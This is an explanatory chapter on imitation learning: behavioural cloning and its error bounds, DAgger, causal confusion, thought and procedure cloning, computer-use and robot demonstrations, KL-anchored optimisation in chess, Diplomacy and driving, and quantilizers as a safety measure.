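Behavioural cloning needs only recordings of a demonstrator doing the task, whereas the methods described so far all need someone or something to judge each step. Training makes the model more likely to take the recorded actions, so the demonstrator's behaviour becomes the standard, whether or not it is good. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) traces the idea back to 1964. Language models learn to predict text in the same way.

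### From a recording to a policy

Behavioural cloning has four stages:

1. A demonstrator does the task while software records each situation and the action that followed.
2. Researchers cut the recordings into pairs, each with a situation sₜ and an action aₜ.
3. They train a network that takes a situation and gives a probability to every possible action.
4. The trained policy works alone. It acts, observes the new situation and acts again.

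The loss, summed over all the steps in all the recordings, is

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's action. Suppose a person filling in a form clicks the date field, types a date and presses Save, and the policy gives these actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 = 1.02. If training raises the last probability to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.43. The loss would be the same if the person had typed the wrong date.

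A screen recording usually contains mouse clicks, keyboard input, and a screenshot before and after each action, as in *Instruction Agent* (2025). A robot recording contains camera images, joint positions and movement commands. Neither includes the demonstrator's reasons or the options they rejected. Skilled demonstrators also seldom get into difficulty, so their recordings contain few examples of recovery.

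Some recordings don't even include the actions. An online tutorial may show a menu opening without any log of the click that opened it. Researchers use an inverse dynamics model to infer the missing actions from changes on the screen. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* presents a model that takes ten consecutive screenshots, covering about two seconds, and infers the key presses, clicks, pointer movements and scrolling. The model learned from screen recordings paired with input logs.

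A model trained to copy recorded trajectories learns the demonstrator's habits along with the necessary steps, because the loss treats both alike. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) warns that cloned annotators inherit the biases of the people who trained them, and that wide use could turn one laboratory's quirks into a standard. It recommends recording several annotators and checking the results against known answers.

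### How small errors accumulate

A cloned policy trains only on situations that its demonstrator reached. A mistake may put it in a situation the demonstrator never reached, where it is more likely to make another.

Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell put a bound on the damage in 2010, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) restate in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let T be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. Then

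cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

The T² comes from the worst case, in which the copy never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at step t then spoils that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. If the chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most ε, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

which is never more than T²ε.

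With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, T²ε is 100. A task of 100 steps can't have more than 100 spoiled steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. If a copy errs with probability 0.01 at each step and never recovers, the exact average is about 37 spoiled steps, and 63% of attempts contain at least one mistake. On a task of 10 steps, the same copy would spoil only about 0.5 steps on average, so making the task ten times longer increases the average number of spoiled steps about seventy times.

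### Labelling the copy's own situations

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects examples from the situations that the copy gets itself into:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrator's recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train a new policy on everything, and repeat.

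After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

cost of the copy ≤ cost of the demonstrator + uTε + a constant

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can recover immediately, u is about 1, and with ε = 0.01 and T = 100 the main term is 1 instead of 100. If recovery takes five steps, the main term is 5. If one wrong action can ruin the whole task, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. The ε in this formula is also a different quantity, because it measures errors in the situations that the learning policies reach. Those situations may be harder to handle than the demonstrator's, so an error rate of 1% may be harder to achieve.

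The researchers tested DAgger on a racing game, using a simple controller that steered a kart based on a shrunken image of the screen. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off. A controller trained by ordinary cloning of a human player did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly identical and contained no examples of recovering from mistakes. DAgger added one lap of labeled data in each round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

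In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the cloned player never saw what to do when it stood right against one and often got stuck there. DAgger added those positions to the training data, and the player learned to get free. DAgger helped much less with reading handwritten words one letter at a time, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. A misread letter affected only a small part of the input for the next one, so mistakes had little chance to build up.

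DAgger needs a demonstrator who is available throughout training and can say what they would do in situations they did not create. De Haan and colleagues point out that this can be unsafe. For example, nobody can put a human driver into every dangerous position a half-trained car might reach.

### When length stops mattering

The T² bound is calculated from a given error rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) instead study how many recordings are needed to train a copy. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, they show that this number need not depend on the length of the task.

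The argument depends on how mistakes are distributed across attempts. Suppose a copy makes many attempts of 100 steps each and gets 1% of all steps wrong. If the mistakes are independent, about 63% of attempts contain at least one. If they all occur in one attempt out of every hundred, the other 99 are perfect, and the average penalty per attempt is at most 1 even if the bad attempt fails completely. Foster and colleagues therefore bound the chance that the copy departs from the demonstrator anywhere in a trajectory. Logarithmic loss suits this purpose because the logarithms of the step probabilities add up to the logarithm of the whole trajectory's probability.

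For a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

reward lost by copying ≤ 8R × ln(2N/δ) ÷ n

where R is the largest possible total reward, N is the number of policies that training chooses between, and n is the number of recordings. The length of the task does not appear. If ln(2N/δ) is 20 and there are 1,600 recordings, the copy loses at most 10% of R, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T instead of T².

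The result requires that the policies under consideration include the demonstrator's own and share their parameters across steps, as a single network does. Learning a separate policy for each step makes ln N grow with the trajectory's length. If the demonstrator's actions vary and every step earns a reward, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T². Because people's actions vary, the most favourable version of the theorem applies better to demonstrations by programs than to those by people.

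Under the favourable conditions, Foster and colleagues also prove that no method of querying the demonstrator during training, including DAgger, can improve on the bound in general. This doesn't contradict the kart experiment, where the first condition almost certainly failed because a linear controller with a 25-by-19-pixel image as input could not represent the human demonstrator's policy. When Foster and colleagues trained networks to copy policies that reinforcement learning had produced for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the shortfall did not grow with trajectory length. They still expect interactive methods to help in practice, in ways the theory does not yet capture.

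### Copying an action without its reason

A policy trained to copy recorded actions can predict them accurately for the wrong reasons, a mistake researchers call causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the policy's input includes the dashboard, it may learn to brake when the light is on. This predicts the recordings very well, but on the road the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy may not brake for a pedestrian. Without the dashboard in its input, the policy has to learn to brake in response to pedestrians instead.

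Giving a policy more information can make it worse because of causal confusion. De Haan and colleagues trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations of control tasks and Atari games, but gave only one network in each pair the demonstrator's previous action as input. That network either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the other or never matched it. In Pong, it predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse.

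They report the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. Information about the car's past path reduced the prediction error on recordings from 0.989 to 0.834. But when driving, the car covered 145 units of distance with this information and 269 without it, and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. The collision counts varied widely, but the other driving measures also got worse.

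*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this form of causal confusion the copycat problem. If a driver changes action on only 2% of steps, a policy that always repeats the previous action will match 98% of the recording, but it will never start a stopped car. The average error rate can therefore be low even when the policy is wrong every time the driver changes action.

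*CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, and more demonstrations with the same arrangement will not correct this. De Haan and colleagues address the problem by training one network to work with many different subsets of its inputs. They then find the right subset by asking the demonstrator about situations in which the resulting policies disagree, or by running the policies and comparing their rewards. *GABRIL* (2025) adds the demonstrator's gaze to the training data as evidence of what they were attending to.

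*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) shows how easily designers can introduce the problem. The researchers keep a large robot policy fixed and train a small module to correct it. When a human operator takes over, the module learns the difference between the operator's action and the one the large policy proposed. If the module is also shown the proposed action, which seems a natural choice, it can cancel that action out and is left to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a handful of corrections. The researchers prove that training the module this way is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch.

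In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large policy alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding a module that took the proposed action as input lowered success to 40%, while adding one without that input raised it to 95%. The operators moved slowly during fine adjustments, partly because of the remote-control equipment, and a module that copied their speed as well as their path reached only 77.5%.

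### Copying thoughts and computations

If copies go wrong because recordings leave out the reasons, one response is to record the reasons too. Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, train an agent to produce a thought in words at every step and then an action that depends on it. With the rest of the agent's inputs left out for brevity, the loss is

L = −Σₜ [α log π(thoughtₜ | sₜ) + log π(aₜ | sₜ, thoughtₜ)]

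where α sets how much the thoughts count. The researchers used α = 2.

They tested the method in BabyAI, a simulated grid of nine rooms with locked doors and coloured objects. A typical mission is to put a key next to the blue ball and then pick up the green key. The agent sees only the 49 squares in front of it. The demonstrator was a program that solved a million missions, and the researchers translated its internal plans into sentences such as "open red door to explore". They compared agents on new missions, with five training runs for each:

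| What the agent copied | Missions completed |
|---|---|
| Actions | 91.2% |
| Actions, with twice the data and a network about four times larger | 92.7% |
| Actions, with the thought-cloning network but no recorded thoughts | 65.5% |
| Actions and thoughts | 96.2% |

The advantage was larger on missions longer or more complex than those in training. It did not come from the larger network or simply from more data. When the researchers supplied the solver's thoughts during the test, the agent completed nearly all missions of every difficulty, so its remaining failures came mostly from poor plans rather than poor execution.

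Copied thoughts can accumulate errors just as copied actions do. In an early version, the agent always received the solver's correct thoughts during training, so it had no practice in abandoning a bad thought when it had to produce its own. One agent decided at step 53 to pick up a blue box and kept trying until the episode ended at step 2,880. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training, which, like DAgger, exposes the learner to its own mistakes.

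The experiment's record of thinking was unusually good because the sentences described the plans that produced the actions. Hu and Clune hope to use online videos of people talking while they work or play. A player who says they need wood for a shelter before nightfall gives a useful reason, but commentary also includes jokes, requests to subscribe and explanations that people invent afterwards. Filtering can remove the irrelevant remarks more easily than the invented explanations.

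Procedure cloning copies the intermediate computations instead of a description of them. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, used mazes in which a search program finds the way. The program spreads outward from the agent's position until it reaches the goal, then traces the route back to find the first move. The researchers saved a snapshot of the search after each expansion, x₀ to x_L, and trained a network to reproduce the sequence before choosing an action:

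p(a, x₀, …, x_L | s) = p(x₀ | s) × p(x₁ | x₀) × … × p(x_L | x_L₋₁) × p(a | x_L)

The experiment used up to 40 mazes for training and 10 new ones for testing. On large mazes, a network that copied only the moves succeeded nearly every time in the training mazes but never in the new ones, because it had memorised routes. The network that copied the search reached 100% on new mazes. The copied steps helped because the network used them to choose its moves. A third network learned to predict the search as a side task without using it to choose moves, and this did not help in the large mazes.

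The gain was smaller in a simulated task where two robot arms swept particles into bowls. The recorded procedure in this task was just the next point the arms should move to. With 1,000 demonstrations, procedure cloning got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the previous best method, which copied only the actions.

Predicting the intermediate steps takes more computation, and designers have to decide how to represent them. In each of these experiments, a program supplied the procedure, so its intermediate states could be saved. A human demonstrator can explain a decision, but there is no equivalent log of how they reached it.

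### Recordings of people using computers

Recordings for computer-use agents now range from thousands of labelled tasks to millions of hours of video. AgentNet, the collection of human demonstrations behind Wang, Wang and colleagues' *OpenCUA* (2025), covers everyday desktop and web work. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) draws on 22,625 of its tasks. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a model trained on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings. People could not label that much video by hand, so the company used an inverse dynamics model to infer the actions.

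Video without action labels has not been enough to make a strong agent. In *VideoAgentTrek* (2025), a model that learned from such video scored 15.78% on OSWorld-Verified, even with extra computation during the test. The benchmark has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, and a program checks the computer's final state after each one. People completed 72.36% of the tasks in the benchmark's original version.

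Developers therefore usually treat cloning as a first stage. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes the common sequence, in which a model first copies demonstrations and then improves through reinforcement learning on whether it completes tasks. Cloning works well for predicting the next few actions, but longer tasks require a model to recover from mistakes, explore and check its work, which demonstrations seldom show. The second stage needs a reliable signal of success, which ordinary desktop software rarely provides. *SCALECUA* (2026) addresses this by generating tasks together with checks for whether the model completed them.

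*Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents had exceeded 85% on OSWorld-Verified by July 2026. An agent that perfectly copied the people in the original test would be expected to score about 72%, so these agents outperform the average demonstrator. Copying only successful attempts could account for part of the difference.

Long tasks remain hard for agents. OSWorld 2.0 has 108 professional tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours and agents about 318 tool calls. The best agent completed 20.6% of them. An error rate of only 0.5% per call would produce roughly that result if every call had to succeed and failures were independent. Real agents can recover from some mistakes, so the calculation only illustrates how rare errors could make most long tasks fail. Recorded failures include forgetting a constraint, missing information that arrives midway and skipping a check.

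A demonstration can also help an agent without being used to train it. *Instruction Agent* converts an expert's recorded demonstration into written step-by-step instructions for the agent. The agent completed 60% of 20 OSWorld tasks that the leading agents of the time had all failed. This result measures how well an agent can follow a known procedure when it doesn't have to find one itself.

### Copying other agents

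Recording people is slow, so many developers now record models instead. *OSGym* (2025) ran existing open-source agents on 1,024 simulated computers at once and collected about 1,420 trajectories a minute. The whole dataset cost $43 in computing. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on this dataset and then with reinforcement learning, scored 56.3% on OSWorld-Verified. The score reflects both stages of training, so it doesn't show how much copying contributed.

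A stronger model's trajectories usually need filtering. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), the language model Qwen3.8-Max examines a working application and tries to build a program that behaves the same way. Automatic tests compare the two programs, and the researchers keep the high-scoring trajectories as training data for other models.

This kind of training copies steps but selects trajectories by outcome, so the training data can include trajectories with faulty steps. This happened when Uesato and colleagues trained a model on its own solutions that had reached the right answer. When the trajectories come from another model, the trained model also learns only that model's process, which may differ from any process a person would follow or approve.

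### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Robotics is the clearest example of how many demonstrations an AI can need to learn a task. *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (Dreczkowski, Vitiello et al., 2025) lists well-known systems that needed roughly 175 to 250 demonstrations per task. One, RT-1, used about 130,000 demonstrations for 744 tasks. A complex two-armed task may need about 8,000.

In their alternative, the robot stores its demonstrations, finds the one that best matches the object in front of it, moves its hand into the corresponding position and replays the recorded motion. With three demonstrations per task, this beat every cloned policy they tried, even when those policies had 50. It also let them teach a robot 1,000 everyday tasks in less than a day, from one demonstration each. The advantage probably won't last as data grow, because replay improved quickly up to about 10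 demonstrations and then levelled off, while a single cloned network was still improving at 50.

A person can demonstrate a task faster with their own body than by steering a robot, but the robot can't copy those movements exactly. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EgoHumanoid-V2*, recorded people closing laptops, opening fridges, pulling curtains and pushing drawers shut with a foot. They trained a humanoid robot on 200 demonstrations of each task, and it scored 51.67% on average, with credit for partial completion. Without the step that adjusts the motions to put the robot's hands and feet in the right places, it scored 21.25%. For closing a laptop, the robot scored 53.33% with 200 human demonstrations and 63.33% with 50 demonstrations recorded by steering the robot. Across the two tasks they compared, each human demonstration took about a quarter of the labour of a steered one.

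Guo and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison between copying and reinforcement learning on outcomes. A robot arm had to insert three kinds of plug into a power strip, with 10 attempts for each:

| Method | Human time | Successful insertions |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning of demonstrations | 5 hours | 10.0% |
| The same policy, retrained with human takeovers added (HG-DAgger) | 2 more hours | 20.0% |
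| The same policy, with a correction module trained on takeovers | 2 more hours | 53.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from demonstrations | 2 hours | 3.3% |

The reinforcement learner received a reward only for a successful insertion, and it never learned a usable policy. With 30 attempts per method, the difference between 10% and 20% is three insertions, but the correction module's lead is much larger. The comparison favours copying when human time is short and success is too rare to learn from. It doesn't show how well reinforcement learning would do with more practice, or if it started from the same pretrained policy as the other methods.

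## Improving results while staying close to human behaviour

Some methods start with a model of what people do, then optimise for better results while keeping the system's behaviour close to that model. Training a policy only to copy people doesn't reward it for improving on them, while training only on results may produce behaviour that people can't predict or work with. How well the combined approach works depends partly on how accurately the model predicts people. Chess is well suited to measuring this accuracy because websites hold hundreds of millions of games by players of known strength.

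### Predicting a player's next move

Most chess programs look for the move most likely to win. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) instead presents Maia, a program built to find the move that a person with a given rating would play, even if it is a mistake.

Weakening a chess engine did not make it play like a weaker person. The researchers tested 15 versions of the engine Stockfish, each limited to a different search depth. The stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones. Leela, an open-source engine that learned by playing against itself, matched people's moves more often than Stockfish did, but each version was about equally accurate for beginners and experts. Neither engine made the mistakes typical of a particular level.

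Maia uses the same type of neural network as Leela, but it learned from games between people and chooses its move without looking ahead. The researchers trained nine versions, one for each 100-point band of ratings from 1100 to 1900, and each was best at predicting the moves of players rated near its band. They also trained a separate network to predict when a player was about to make a serious mistake. Maia predicts only the move, but a later chess model, Allie, also predicts how long the player will think.

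Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine versions with a single model that takes both players' ratings as input. They measured how often each program predicted the move that a person actually played, for three groups of players:

| Program | Skilled | Advanced | Master | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| Leela, best version | 40.5% | 44.5% | 48.7% | 44.5% |
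| Maia 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% | 48.8% |
| Maia 1500 | 50.8% | 52.6% | 50.8% | 51.4% |
| Maia 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% | 51.3% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% | 53.3% |

Players with the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, so an accuracy of 53% is better than it may sound. Maia-2's predictions are also more consistent across ratings. The original Maia models, which are separate, might predict that players at one level would find the right move, slightly better players would miss it, and even better players would find it again. The predicted chance of the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of randomly sampled positions for Maia-2, compared with 1% for the original models. Tang and colleagues want to use such models for teaching, where it helps to know what a slightly better player would do.

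A model can predict single moves well and still play at the wrong strength. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the Maia chess model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 plays clearly below their level, except in very fast games. Unlike strong players, Maia doesn't plan ahead. The weakest Maia models can instead play better than the people they copy, because a model that picks the most common move averages away each person's individual blunders.

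### A penalty for departing from human behaviour

In human-anchored optimisation, the model of people, often a behavioural clone, serves as an anchor. The policy π maximises

E[Q(a)] − λ × D(π ‖ π_human)

Here Q(a) is the expected value of action a, and λ sets how strongly the anchor pulls. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

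D(π ‖ π_human) = Σₐ π(a) × ln[π(a) ÷ π_human(a)]

The divergence is zero when the policy acts exactly as the human model predicts, and it grows as the policy favours actions that people seldom take. The policy with the highest score is

π(a) ∝ π_human(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The probability of each action is its value on the right-hand side divided by the sum of those values over all actions.

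Suppose people play a familiar move worth 0.5 80% of the time and a better move worth 1.0 the other 20%. With λ = 0.5, the familiar move has a weight of 0.8 × e¹ = 2.17 and the better one 0.2 × e² = 1.48, so the policy plays them about 60% and 40% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.8 × e⁵ = 119 and 0.2 × e¹⁰ = 4,405, so the policy plays them about 3% and 97% of the time.

Comparing three policies at λ = 0.5 shows why the compromise wins:

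| Policy | Chance of the better move | Expected value | Divergence | Value minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy people exactly | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Follow the formula | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| Always play the better move | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

A move with a human probability of zero keeps a probability of zero, however good it is. A rare move can still become more likely than a common one if its value is high enough. With λ = 0.1, a move that people play a thousandth as often as another becomes equally likely if its value is higher by 0.1 × ln(1,000), or about 0.69.

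Jacob and colleagues tested this trade-off in chess and Go by adding a short look-ahead search to models trained on human games. Earlier work had shown that this kind of search approximately maximises value with a KL penalty for departing from the original model. The search raised the 1900 Maia chess model's accuracy in predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3%, and that of a model of professional Go players from 57.8% to 58.5%, presumably because people plan too. The models with search also won more than 85% of games against the same models without it. When the researchers weakened the penalty further, the chess model's accuracy fell to 52.4%, lower than without search.

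### Cooperating with people in Diplomacy

Systems that learn by playing copies of themselves have become stronger than any person at two-player games such as Go, which AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. Cooperation is harder to learn this way, because copies of one system can settle on conventions that people don't share.

Researchers have studied this problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. All players reveal their orders at the same time, and they need help from rivals to do well. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

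The value of a move in this game depends on what the other six players do, so on each turn Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, simulates many rounds of choices for all seven players. In every round, each simulated player applies a version of the formula above, using the average value of its moves against the choices the others have made so far. The program then plays according to its average policy over the rounds.

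With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the imitation model did. Against six copies of the imitation model, it scored 1.4 times as much as that model did. With λ = 0.001, a weaker pull towards human play, piKL scored about 5% higher than the same kind of search without that pull and was about 6% more accurate at predicting human orders.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used the method to train agents called Diplodocus by reinforcement learning. The agents draw a different λ for each simulated player in each round, to allow for differences in how closely the other players follow the human model. They choose their own moves using a very low λ, usually 0.0001.

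The researchers entered four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. An equal share of the points would be about 14% for each of the seven players.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score | Rank among 43 regular players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger human anchor | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
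| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker human anchor | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | Finding the best replies to a clone of human players | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play with no human data | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Three expert players also judged the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. All three picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

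Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. Nothing held BRBot's own moves close to human play, so its score suggests that the advantage over DORA may come more from practising against realistic opponents than from the agent's own resemblance to people. In games among AI agents, however, Diplodocus beat BRBot by a wide margin, scoring 28% to 29% against 18%. The researchers attribute this to BRBot having learned to exploit blunders that the clone makes but real people rarely do.

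*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) applies the same ideas to Hanabi, a cooperative card game. It uses a range of λ values to represent players of different skill, and trains a partner that responds well to them. The anchor is always the original clone of human players. If each round of training were anchored to the previous round's policy, small departures from human play could add up to conventions that no person would recognise.

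### Driving among recorded people

Drivers also depend on conventions. A simulated car trained only to reach its destination without crashing could learn to drive on either side of the road, and if all the other cars are copies of it, it can safely drive much closer to them than a person would.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained cars in a simulator with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a small penalty for departing from a clone of human drivers, which was trained on only 30 minutes of recordings. Their penalty reverses the divergence to D(π_human ‖ π), which penalises a policy for neglecting actions that people take. In the two-move example with λ = 0.5, this version gives the familiar move a probability of 0.55, slightly below the earlier 0.60. With λ = 0.1, it gives that move 0.15,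 well above the earlier 0.03. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form of the penalty mattered little in their games.

On the training scenes, when the same policy controlled every car, anchored and unanchored cars both reached their goals about 93% of the time. The anchored cars' average distance from the recorded human route was 0.54, compared with 1.32 for the unanchored cars. The difference was larger when one trained car drove among replayed human drivers, where the unanchored car collided in 24.2% of runs and the anchored car in 10.1%. In new scenes, the figures were 27.3% and 14.7%. The clone collided about as often as the anchored car in new scenes, at 14.4%, but it reached its goal only 44% of the time, compared with 76% for the anchored car.

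Although the clone drove poorly, the cars anchored to it left the road much less often than it did. Reinforcement learning corrected many of the clone's mistakes, but stronger anchoring brought some of them back.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the experiment with a much faster simulator and the equivalent of about 63 years of practice. They varied the amount of human data and tested each car among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenes:

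| Training | Human data | Reached goal safely | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | None | 96.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 94.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 96.8% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 97.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 97.6% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation, then fine-tuning | 52 days | 65.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |

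Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds but left the overall success rate almost unchanged, partly because the cars left the road more often. With ten minutes of data, the success rate was lower than with none. The cars improved mainly in how they drove around others. They kept a greater distance and gave way at junctions, and the share of at-fault collisions with an impact above 15 mph fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

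They also drove more slowly, taking 64 steps (6.4 seconds) on average to finish a scene instead of 38 (3.8 seconds). The reward favoured arriving as soon as possible, whereas people are usually content to arrive on time.

On a standard measure of realism, the anchored cars scored 0.725, the unanchored ones 0.680 and the imitation model 0.755. The imitation model was the most realistic driver but not the safest. All these tests used recorded drivers, who can't brake or swerve in response, so some collisions were unavoidable and the results may not carry over to real roads. In the 200 most difficult scenes, the anchored cars' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

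### Building behaviour from human movements

A penalty lets a policy depart from human behaviour if the reward is high enough. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, impose a stricter limit with a method called Macro Action Quantization, or MAQ:

1. Software cuts human recordings into short sequences of actions, up to nine in their experiments.
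2. A neural network learns a small codebook of typical sequences and how to adapt each one to the current situation.
3. The agent learns by reinforcement which codebook entry to choose.
4. It carries out the whole sequence, then chooses again.

The agent can combine these pieces in new ways, but it can't invent a new kind of movement. The researchers tested MAQ with a simulated robot hand that had to open a door, hammer a nail, twirl a pen and move a ball. They had 25 human demonstrations of each task and added MAQ to three reinforcement learning algorithms (RLPD, SAC and IQL).

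Nineteen people then judged videos of the results. In one test, they saw a person's demonstration next to an agent's attempt and were asked which was the person's. In another, they chose the more human-like of two videos, either of which could show an agent. The similarity score in the table is 0 for random movement and 1 for a match as close as that between two people's demonstrations.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Similarity to people | Mistaken for the person | Comparisons won |
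|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 11% | 0.16 | 24% | 43% |
| IQL | 14% | 0.21 | 13% | 38% |
| IQL with MAQ | 39% | 0.63 | 32% | 61% |
| SAC | 19% | −0.49 | 19% | 14% |
| SAC with MAQ | 28% | 0.56 | 34% | 61% |
| RLPD | 68% | 0.10 | 24% | 38% |
| RLPD with MAQ | 52% | 0.56 | 39% | 71% |
| Human demonstrations | – | 1 | – | 74% |

MAQ made every algorithm look more human. It helped the two weaker algorithms complete more tasks, probably because human movements gave them a useful start, but it reduced the success of the strongest, RLPD, which drove in the nail every time without MAQ and 56% of the time with it.

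RLPD with MAQ achieved 71%, close to the human demonstrations' 74%, but both figures include easy wins against clumsy agents. In the more demanding direct test, judges mistook the best agent for a person 39% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart.

The judges' comments describe differences that the success rate doesn't measure. The agent trained with plain RLPD opened the door by pressing the handle with the back of its hand while pulling, which one judge called rude. With MAQ added, the agent gripped the handle, turned it and pulled.

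### Quantilizers

Acting like a person can also limit the harm a system does when its designers have specified the goal badly. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer for this purpose. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it ranks the actions a person might take by how well they serve the stated goal, then picks one at random from the best fraction q, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10%.

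Starting with the best action, the agent gives each action a chance equal to its human probability divided by q, until the chances add up to 1. In the two-move example with q = 0.5, the better move gets 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.40 and the familiar one gets the remaining 0.60. With q = 1, the agent imitates people. As q approaches zero, it always picks the best action that people ever take.

The guarantee follows from that division. Let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is zero or more and which the designers need not know. Since no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is for a person,

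expected harm = Σₐ π_q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σₐ [π_human(a) ÷ q] × c(a) = (expected human harm) ÷ q

If one human plan in 1,000 causes a disaster, a 0.01-quantilizer causes one at most 10% of the time. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same guarantee achieves the stated goal better.

The penalty in human-anchored optimisation gives a much looser guarantee. If values range from 0 to 1, its formula can make the AI almost e^(1/λ) times as likely as a person to take an action, or about 22,000 times when λ is 0.1. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that developers already use a KL penalty to keep language models close to their earlier versions when training them on human feedback. The commenter thinks Taylor's distinctive contribution was the proof of optimality. The proof matters most when designers have a policy they know to be safe but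 know almost nothing about what could go wrong.

The bound offers little protection when even a small human risk becomes unacceptable once multiplied by 1/q. The actual risk is also close to the bound in the cases that matter most, because if harmful shortcuts are the best way to achieve the stated goal, nearly all of them will fall within the top fraction.

Repeated decisions weaken the bound further. An agent that applies a 0.1-quantilizer to three decisions in a row can make a particular sequence 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it is for a person. Applying the quantilizer once, to whole plans, keeps the factor at 10 but requires a model of complete human plans. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions by assuming costs are independent and gives an algorithm that is not fundamentally slower than ordinary optimisation.

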